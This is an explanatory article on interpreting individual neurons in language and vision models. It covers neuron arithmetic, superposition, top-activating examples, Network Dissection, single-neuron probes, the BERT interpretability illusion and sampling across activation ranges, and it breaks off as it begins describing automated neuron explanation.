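# Interpreting individual neurons in language and multimodal models

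## Neurons, features and the models that contain them

Neuron interpretation is the attempt to say in words what a single unit of an artificial neural network represents. A large network has hundreds of thousands of these units or more, and researchers have described individual ones that respond to a region of the world, an emotion, a famous person or Python code. The practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, and the numbers that pass through the network correspond to its variables. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. A network's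 variables have no names, so researchers have to find them first, and single neurons are the obvious place to look.

### What a neuron computes

A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

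A plain neuron has a read-in vector r, a write-out vector w and a nonlinear function φ. If x is the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size, and b is a constant, the neuron's activation is

a = φ(r · x + b)

and the neuron adds a · w to the residual stream. The product r · x is large when x points roughly along r, so the read-in vector determines what the neuron detects and the write-out vector determines what it contributes. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small case with the common function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.666, and since that is positive it is also the activation. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets about −3.02 from the same inputs and stays at zero.

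Most recent language models use a gated neuron instead, which has two read-in vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma among the families that do. One vector, v, produces a gate value g = v · x. The other produces u = r · x. The activation is the product

a = σ(g) · u

Here σ is usually the Swish function, g / (1 + e^(−g)), although many texts use the same letter for the sigmoid. Swish is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large, so the activation has no upper limit. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the large gate values makes trained models of this kind worse, but that models trained from the start with a gate that falls back to zero can do without them.

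The gate determines whether the neuron is active, and the sign of u determines whether it adds or subtracts its write-out vector. If g is 3, σ(g) is about 2.86. With u at 2, the activation is 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times the vector to the residual stream. With u at −2, it subtracts the same amount. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate opens when the model predicts a verb and whose other two vectors both lie along the direction for the next token "review". When the gate is open, the neuron makes "review" more likely if it is already a candidate, and pushes the residual stream further away from "review" if it already points away. A list of the inputs with the highest activations would show only cases where the neuron makes "review" more likely. For this reason, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attach a plus or minus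 to each neuron's label and treat the two signs separately.

The choice of which end to call positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of r and w together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Swish also dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, so a weak negative activation can come from a mildly negative g and a positive u. For example, when g is −1, σ(g) is about −0.27, so a u of 2 gives an activation of −0.54.

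A "neuron for X" detects X, but it may then strengthen X or erase it. Gerstner and Schütze compared the read-in and write-out vectors of the neurons in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, the typical neuron tended to add more of the direction it detected, while in the late layers it tended to remove that direction.

### Why the axes of a layer might mean something

A single neuron may not represent any concept. The model could represent "dog" as a direction that combines a thousand neurons, in which case no single neuron would represent dogs.

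*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual argument for expecting individual neurons to be interpretable, starting with a case where that expectation fails. If the vectors that represent words at a model's input are all multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them are multiplied by its inverse, the numbers along every axis change but the model behaves exactly as before, so nothing about how the model works favours the original axes.

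The same trick fails inside a feed-forward layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's number separately. If two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns the pair into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the computation depends on the axes along which the nonlinearity acts. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. Olah compares this to a processor whose operations work on bytes. Programs for it tend to keep related information within a byte, though this isn't required.

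Unlike the neuron activations, the layer's output has no elementwise function acting on it, and its axes are not privileged. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, each feed-forward layer has 14,336 neurons, whose contributions add up to a vector of only 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits (small sets of units that account for a behaviour) had treated these output coordinates as "neurons" when comparing neurons with other units. They tested the difference on sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". They ranked units by estimated contribution, kept the top ones, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. Circuits made of true neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output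 coordinates, and they hypothesise that this is because the activations have a privileged basis.

None of this guarantees that a neuron has a readable meaning. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the upcoming output, that the model represents. This definition is loose, and attempts to make it more precise have had little success. Olah objects to calling any function of the input a feature, because "car or cat" would then qualify as readily as "car". Limiting the word to properties that people can name would exclude anything a model represents that people do not understand. Olah prefers to think of features as the independent units that a representation breaks down into, or as the properties that would each have their own neuron if the network had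 enough neurons.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues found that monosemantic neurons, such as those that detect curves, were common in the early layers of some vision models, but thought they were rare in large language models.

Their explanation is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three features and two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let the neurons be gated, so that activations can take either sign, and place the features at equal angles of 120 degrees:

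- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap of two features is the dot product of their directions. For A and B it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. For B and C it is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and for A and C it is also −0.5. To detect a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
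|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present, because ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5 that the overlaps produce for the other two. When two are present, each registers at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rare. If each feature appears independently on 5% of inputs, about one in twenty of the inputs with any feature has more than one. If each appears on half of inputs, the share is 57%.

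When neuron 1 is studied alone, its highest activations all come from A, which looks like a clean result. Its negative activations come from B and C, and its activation alone doesn't distinguish them. An activation of 0.5 could mean a weak A, or A and B both at full strength. Ablating the neuron, which here means setting its activation to zero, erases A completely and weakens B and C by a quarter each. A description based only on the highest activations would be accurate but would miss B and C, two of the three features the neuron helps to store.

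Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks without a nonlinearity never stored more features than they had dimensions, but networks with a ReLU at the output did once the features became rare enough. The directions representing those features formed opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. This demonstrates that training can produce superposition without anyone arranging the directions by hand. They left open how far this geometry carries over to real models.

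Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one explanation for it. Two features laid along slanted directions in two neurons would make both neurons polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons. A rotation would separate those two features, but no rotation can separate three features in two neurons. A neuron that seems to respond to a jumble may also be responding to one property that people have no word for. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are networks that re-express a layer through many rarely active learned features, in an attempt to recover directions such as A, B and C.

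### Models that take in images

Some of the best-known neurons come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. Each training step scores the similarity of all N × N combinations of N images and their N captions, then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score high and the rest score low. The training set had 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP only scores how well a caption fits an image and does not generate text.

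One version of the image encoder is a transformer and another is a convolutional network, where "neuron" can mean two things. A convolutional layer slides each of its small filters over the whole image, so each filter, or channel, produces a map with one activation for every position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single point on that map. It is more common to count the whole channel as one neuron, and this usage suits questions about meaning.

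The other kind of multimodal model is a language model that receives images through an adapter. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA, an early and simple design. CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of vectors, a single matrix converts each one to the size of a word vector, and the language model takes in these "visual tokens" along with the words of the question. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which a two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of image vectors into one token. The model also feeds visual tokens from several layers of the encoder directly into matching layers of the language model.

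In most current models, the encoder and the language model are trained together. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, returned to the older method of training only an adapter, in this case one with 50 million parameters, between a frozen vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters. Frozen designs are convenient for interpretation because everything the language model's neurons represent was learned from text alone.

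They also make it harder to tell where a model recognises an object. Lee and colleagues examined a photograph of a dog on grass with a method that estimates how each layer's state affects each word's final score. The image positions showing the dog already favoured "dog" by layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier could separate object from background almost perfectly using the adapter's output, and the whole language model improved on this very little. A "dog" neuron halfway up such a model may therefore help put into words what the model has already recognised.

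### From brain cells to network units

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea that one cell might stand for one person to the 1960s, when the neuroscientists Konorski and Lettvin proposed "gnostic" and "grandmother" cells. Nobody could look for such cells then, but epilepsy surgery eventually made the search possible, since doctors leave electrodes in some patients' brains for days to locate the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed eight such patients about 90 pictures a session and recorded 993 units, meaning single cells or small groups that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One well-known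 unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her in costume as Catwoman and to her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Another responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so the response seems to have followed what the patient believed the picture showed.

Some of the units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded responded to two people, and if each cell responded to only one subject, a search through 90 pictures would almost never find it. They therefore did not conclude that each concept has its own cell. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, attribute each concept to an assembly of cells. They also report a unit, recorded four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton's wedding, that responded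 to each of them and to the two together. Recent recordings confirm that concept cells exist and are a minority. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 86 that responded to exactly one picture and to its written name. They had already excluded 25 units that responded to more than one picture, so the 86 are exclusive partly by definition.

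In 2021 OpenAI explicitly compared a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP to the Halle Berry cell. Feucht and Bau include a sceptical comment on the analogy. CLIP is trained to link pictures with words, so such neurons are less surprising there than in a brain. Gabriel Kreiman, a member of the 2005 team, has since come to doubt that line of work.

### Three questions about a neuron

Networks have a large practical advantage over patients, because an experimenter can run millions of inputs through a network, record every activation exactly and change any of them at will. To find what activates a neuron, researchers search a dataset for the inputs that produce its strongest activations, at both ends of the range if the neuron is gated. To find what the neuron does, they examine its write-out vector, or change its activation and observe the output. To find what drives it, they trace its activation back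 to upstream neurons, the ones in earlier layers that contribute to it.

The answers can differ. A neuron might activate on descriptions of dark clouds, raise the logit of "umbrella" and depend on earlier neurons that respond to weather reports. "Rain neuron" would be a reasonable name for it, but the name would be an inference, because rain itself appears in none of the three answers.

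## Finding the inputs that activate a neuron

Most interpretations of a neuron start from the inputs that activate it. The simplest method is to run a large collection of text or images through the model, sort the inputs by the neuron's activation and read the ones at the top. This is efficient because one pass over the data covers every neuron, and the top inputs often share a clear theme. But they show only a tiny and unusual part of the neuron's behavior, and several other methods exist partly to address this limitation.

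### Top-activating examples

For a language model, the researcher records the neuron's activation at every token, finds the highest values and prints each of those tokens with some surrounding text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows four such excerpts for a neuron in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The activation peaks on "apologies", "apologize" and, in two excerpts, "apology", so the obvious label is "apology neuron". The strongest excerpt, "So first, my apologies for taking a month", has an activation of 23, and the weakest about 13.

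A gated neuron needs two such lists, one for each sign of its activation. A convolutional channel also needs a rule for reducing its map of activations to one number. Sorting by the highest value on the map favours images with one small matching patch, while sorting by the average favours images that match all over.

The list supports only the claim that there is an apology nearby when this neuron's activation is very high, at least in text like the text that was searched. It doesn't show how many apologies fail to activate the neuron, or what sort of text gives it an activation of 3.

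### Synthesising an input

Researchers can also build the input from scratch, a technique known as feature visualization. Feucht and Bau trace it to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan, which was to find

x* = argmax a(x), over all inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input. Without a limit on size, the search could often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast. It starts from a random image. A program works out how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times while the network's weights stay fixed. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images for early neurons showed lines and curves in particular positions, and the images for late neurons showed entire digits.

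When an image is optimized to activate a neuron, every part of it is there because it raises the activation. A photograph of a ski slope that activates the neuron also contains sky, trees and people, any of which could be the cause. However, optimization shows only one extreme input, which may not resemble anything the network ever receives.

This drawback is severe for text. A word can't be changed gradually into another word, so Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, let the input be any weighted mixture of the 30,522 vocabulary items of BERT, an early language model from Google. They optimised such a mixture for each of 924 units (outputs of BERT's layers, so not neurons in the strict sense). The optimised mixtures produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word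 for each unit, which they found by trying the whole vocabulary.

The optimised inputs did not resemble words. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.12, compared with 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words use only about 3% of a unit's potential and that explanations in terms of words are therefore unfaithful. That seems too strong, because BERT only ever receives real tokens. An activation of 42.5 may never occur in use, and how a unit would behave at that level matters little for explaining what it does on text. The experiment is better evidence against using feature visualization for language than against interpreting units from real examples.

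### Network Dissection

Someone still has to look at the images and name what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a calculation. They assembled a dataset that marks, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. For each channel, the procedure runs as follows:

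1. Collect the channel's activation map for every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of all positions exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either.

The ratio in the last step is the intersection over union, or IoU. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set of labelled ones, both taken over the whole dataset, then

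IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The channel's label is the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the dataset has a million pixels, so 5,000 of them exceed the threshold. If lamps cover 8,000 pixels and 2,000 of these exceed the threshold, the union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.18. That is well above the cutoff, so the neuron would count as a lamp detector, although 60% of the pixels that exceed the threshold show something other than a lamp.

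Scores near the cut-off are harder to interpret because very different channels can have the same IoU. If a channel's strong activations mark 5,000 pixels, all showing sky, and sky covers 100,000 pixels in total, the IoU is 5,000 / 100,000 = 0.05. A second channel might also mark 5,000 pixels, including all 250 that show doorknobs. Its IoU for doorknobs is 250 / 5,000 = 0.05, even though 95% of the pixels it marks show something else.

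*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method because even the showcase channels reach an IoU of 30% at most, only a small fraction of channels pass the 4% cut-off in the network that did best, and Bau and colleagues give no reason for setting the cut-off so low. The sky example partly answers the complaint about low scores, because a common concept can't score high when the method marks only 0.5% of positions. The doorknob example supports the complaint about the cut-off. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This is a good defence of comparisons between networks, but it does little to justify the label on any particular channel.

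According to the same critique, overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the channel for the concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) had already partly tested this by removing channels and measuring how much worse classification became.

Labels also depend on the list of concepts. Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the dataset had few labels for simple patterns. The procedure labelled one channel "crosswalk" that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

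The most valuable result may be a test of whether it makes sense to label single channels. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation afterwards classifies images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. This is direct evidence, at least for an image classifier, that a layer's individual axes match more concepts than random directions do.

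### Probing with one neuron

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for a neuron that responds to it. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to k neurons. With k = 1, the probe amounts to a threshold on one neuron's activation. They tested more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in the middle layers they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to properties such as "this is Python code".

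To evaluate a probe, they compared its predictions with the labels on text that it was not trained on. Writing TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the neuron's activations that have the feature
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the feature's occurrences that activate the neuron
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

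F1 can be computed from the overlap score, IoU. Since IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN), F1 is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Precision and recall are more informative separately than when combined into F1. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test tokens are French. One neuron is active on 400 tokens, of which 380 are French, so its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.38. A second neuron is active on 3,000 tokens, of which 950 are French, so its precision is 0.32 and its recall is 0.95. Both have an F1 of roughly 0.5, but neither is simply a French neuron, because the first is inactive on most French tokens and the second is active mostly on tokens that aren't French.

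High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns. Low precision with high recall may mean that the neuron represents something broader or that it is polysemantic, and examining the false positives can help distinguish the two. If the second neuron's 2,050 false positives are mostly Spanish and Italian, it probably detects Romance languages, but if they are unrelated inputs such as chemical formulas and cricket scores, it is probably polysemantic.

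A probe's results depend on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a search for a "politician" neuron. If the negatives are only the names of people who are not politicians, the probe can't distinguish a politician neuron from one that responds to anything political. If the negatives are random tokens, it can't distinguish a politician neuron from one that responds to people in general.

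A probe can also succeed with a neuron that has little to do with the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed Gemma 3 4B for 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", using negatives that contained only one word of the pair. In each of the first six layers, single neurons achieved an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Yet the top-activating example for the best neuron contained the pair in 0.0% of cases. A neuron can help tell "social security" from "national security" while responding far more strongly to something else. Probing results should therefore be checked against top-activating examples, just as conclusions from those examples should be checked by measuring precision and recall.

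### The interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about top-activating examples comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit, they read the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

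The Quora questions that most strongly activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Any one of these lists would have been convincing evidence for a label, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

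To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in the top examples for 80% of the units, compared with 14% of the random sets. This suggests the annotators were mostly finding real patterns, but the patterns often changed with the dataset. The average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

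Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, and the regions are separate enough that a simple classifier can tell which dataset a sentence came from. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Third, people are good at seeing patterns, with one annotator reporting an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

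The units in this experiment were coordinates of the final vector for a special token at the start of each sentence, not neurons in the strict sense. People often use this vector as a summary of the whole sentence. Its coordinates are not a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to have individual meanings, and random directions did indeed do just as well, with patterns in 82% of cases. Bau and colleagues found the opposite when they rotated AlexNet, but they measured overlap with labelled pixels, which is a much stricter test than asking people to spot patterns. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many MLP neurons are interpretable. Its lesson about data still applies to them, since reading top examples from only one dataset would not have revealed the problem.

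Some signs of meaning did hold up. For each unit, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of unit-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four, which is far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once. But a list of the ten top sentences would be a poor way to discover such a trend.

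### Further down the range

A second problem, which remains even with perfect data, is that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may be consistent while those that activate it less strongly are mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with a sorting task. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts that activated one unit, ten that activated another, and one more that belonged with one of the two sets, and asked it to decide which set. The task is easy if each unit responds to one clear thing. They ran 500 trials for each configuration.

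One study compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the rarely active learned features of transcoders, using ten excerpts for each unit. When these were the excerpts with the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the excerpts were instead drawn from across the activation range, one from each of ten equal-sized groups, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably compared with those of the transcoder features. Even this wider sample left out the weakest activations, because a neuron counted as active on a token only if it was among the strongest in its layer.

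The 4,096 strongest positive activations of neuron 5039, in the same layer, fall into separate clusters for "red", for "transparent" and "clarity", for "display", for "visible" and for "redirect". Some of these may be related to visibility, but "red" and "redirect" seem more likely to be linked by spelling. Someone who reads only ten excerpts may see just one or two of the clusters.

A neuron's behavior at lower activations might not matter if those activations had no effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect of activations at different levels in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one channel at a time to zero, recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image, and added up the sizes of the changes. They then calculated what share of the total came from the images with the highest activations.

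| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of the channel's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The strongest activations have the largest individual effects (an image in the top 100 matters about eight times as much as an average one), but there are very few of them. Impact is more concentrated in late layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, than in the first layer, where they account for 12%. These figures probably overstate the importance of weak activations somewhat, because Oikarinen and Weng add up the size of each change regardless of its direction, so tiny fluctuations over thousands of irrelevant images count towards the total. Still, an explanation based on 15 images is unlikely to describe the other 99.7% of the impact.

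In one late channel, the high activations came from snow and skiing, and lower ones came from dog-like animals. Another channel responded to birds at all activation levels, with different kinds of bird at different levels. A description based only on the top examples would miss the first channel's response to dog-like animals and would cover too few kinds of bird for the second.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that a unit typically represents several concepts, each in its own band of activation. They studied coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers, again not MLP neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, they examined how news stories on four topics activated each unit. For the units most strongly associated with a topic, each topic's activations formed a bell curve with a different centre. In one unit, typical technology stories about microchips fell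 in the middle of the technology range. Stories towards the upper edge were partly about business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet. Stories towards the lower edge were about a supercomputer record and about genes that turned mice into marathon runners.

Haider and colleagues assign each topic the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the topic's activations. To test the idea, they tried to make the model fail on one topic by setting a selected 30% of the units to zero, either always or only when the activation was within the topic's range. Both methods cut accuracy on the target topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when the units were always set to zero and by 48 when they were set to zero only within the range.

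So the ranges help, but a loss of 48 points on the wrong topics shows that they overlap a great deal. This is unsurprising because each range is five standard deviations wide, so two topics with equally wide curves would need means at least that far apart for their ranges to be separate. It is also unclear whether the finding extends to real neurons. The activations that Shabalin and Piotrowski plot for a gated neuron form a sharp peak at zero with long tails on both sides, unlike a set of neighbouring bell curves. The level of an activation can carry information about which concept is present, but concepts are unlikely to have neatly separate ranges.

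### Neurons that respond to an absence

Some concepts can't appear among a neuron's top examples because the neuron responds to their absence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron has a negative connection to an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and a positive connection to something else that provides its activation.

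A channel for Border Collies, for example, may also respond to the absence of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Its top images will show Border Collies and no Leonbergers, but also no teapots or bicycles, so nobody could tell from the images that the absence of Leonbergers matters. Feature visualization has the same limitation, because the search removes anything that lowers the activation.

Hesse and colleagues therefore looked for the image patches that lower a channel's activation most. They measured the activation before the nonlinearity, because ReLU would turn all negative values into zero. They then pasted a small patch into a random corner of each of the 100 images that activated each channel most. In VGG19, an image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a suppressing patch. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18,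 0.16 and 0.03. The effect in a vision transformer was smaller.

The comparison with random patches matters because any foreign object in the corner of a photograph might disturb the network a little. It is convincing evidence that these channels are actively suppressed, though only for image classifiers. Such effects would be easy to overlook in language models with gated neurons. An input that pushes the gate far below zero gives an activation close to zero, so it would appear at neither end of a list sorted by activation. A researcher would have to sort by the gate value to find it.

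### The case for the strongest activations

There is also good evidence for the top of the range. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions derived from a model's activations, often using labelled examples. A token's score for "joy" is the dot product of its vector with the joy direction. The scores were very noisy. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the other tokens.

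The strongest scores were much more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues predicted that an image or text contained a concept if its single highest-scoring token passed a threshold. On a standard set of everyday photographs, this reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all the tokens and 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was present. Detection worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold, because lower thresholds let in too much noise. One explanation, based on a mathematical analysis, is that attention that both reads and writes along a concept's direction will, up to a point, widen the gaps between already high scores faster than the gaps between the rest.

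This only appears to contradict the findings on lower activations. Goldberg and colleagues want to detect whether a concept is present, so they can ignore every ambiguous token. Someone who wants to know what a neuron does can't, because those tokens may account for most of its effect. Concept vectors are also built from known concepts, whereas a neuron may not correspond to one. Features from sparse autoencoders were an exception to the pattern, with similar results whether the threshold admitted a little of the range or a lot.

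If a concept covers 1% of a collection of ten million tokens, the top 5% to 10% of its tokens number 5,000 to 10,000. A list of ten examples then includes at most 0.2% of even the part that Goldberg and colleagues found trustworthy.

### An invented neuron and a way to sample it

The neuron in the following table is invented, as are its excerpts and activations. The token with the peak activation is in italics.

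| Part of the range | Activation | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 to 9 | "all flights from Oslo were *cancelled*"; "the airline *scrapped* its evening service" |
| Middle | 3 to 5 | "the wedding is *off*"; "rain *stopped* the match"; "the two terms *cancel*, leaving 3x" |
| Bottom | 0.1 to 0.5 | "she bought a *blue* chair"; "closed on *Mondays*"; "the river *bends* north" |
| Negative end | −6 to −4 | "the concert will go ahead as *planned*" |

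The top excerpts suggest a neuron for cancelled flights. The middle ones make it look more like a neuron for planned events that don't take place, and flights may dominate the top only because the collection contained a lot of travel news. The line of algebra doesn't fit. The neuron might have a second meaning, or it might respond partly to the word "cancel", which a researcher could check with "the two terms vanish, leaving 3x", since it expresses the same idea without that word. The bottom excerpts have no clear theme, and it would be a mistake to invent one. The negative end suggests that the neuron represents a contrast between events that are called off and events that go ahead.

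The following procedure would produce a table like this one and guard against the main errors:

1. **Use several collections of different kinds**, such as news, fiction and code, and keep a separate list for each. In the BERT experiment, the ten highest activations from one source were often all higher than the ten highest from another, so a combined list could have come entirely from one source.
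2. **Record both signs of the activation**, and for a gated neuron the gate value as well.
3. **Take the ten strongest excerpts, then draw at random from bands of equal width** down to zero. Ten groups with equal numbers of tokens would be a poor choice here, because most activations lie close to zero and nearly all the groups would end up there. Allow only one excerpt per document, so that a single odd web page can't fill a band.
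4. **Count the tokens in each band.** If the top band has 50 tokens and the middle one has 20,000, the description should give weight to the middle.
5. **Mix in sets of random excerpts** and have the reader look for patterns without knowing which sets are which. If the reader finds as many patterns in the random sets, the others mean little.
6. **Test the description on new text**, and calculate precision and recall for each band. The negatives should include near misses, such as flights that leave on time and cancelled subscriptions.
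7. **Look for absences** by adding a candidate concept to strong examples. The activation should fall by clearly more than it does when the addition is neutral.

Automatic systems that write descriptions from excerpts need the same care, because a language model can't describe parts of the activation range that its excerpts leave out. For the invented neuron, a careful label would give both the meaning and the range: "planned events that don't take place, above 3; no clear meaning below 1; possibly also the word 'cancel' in other senses".

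## Writing and testing descriptions of neurons automatically

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert needed about 3.6 minutes to read one neuron's top excerpts and describe what they had in common. At that pace, one person would need almost 14 years of full-time work to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and twice as long to describe positive and negative activations separately. Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions, which now costs a few cents per neuron. Testing the descriptions is harder, because a description can do very well on the most common test and still be wrong about the neuron much of the time.

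### Explain, simulate, score

Most later work builds on a procedure from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The model under study was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 did both the writing and the testing, in three steps for each neuron:

1. Run 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL, show GPT-4 the 20 with the highest activations, and ask for a short description.
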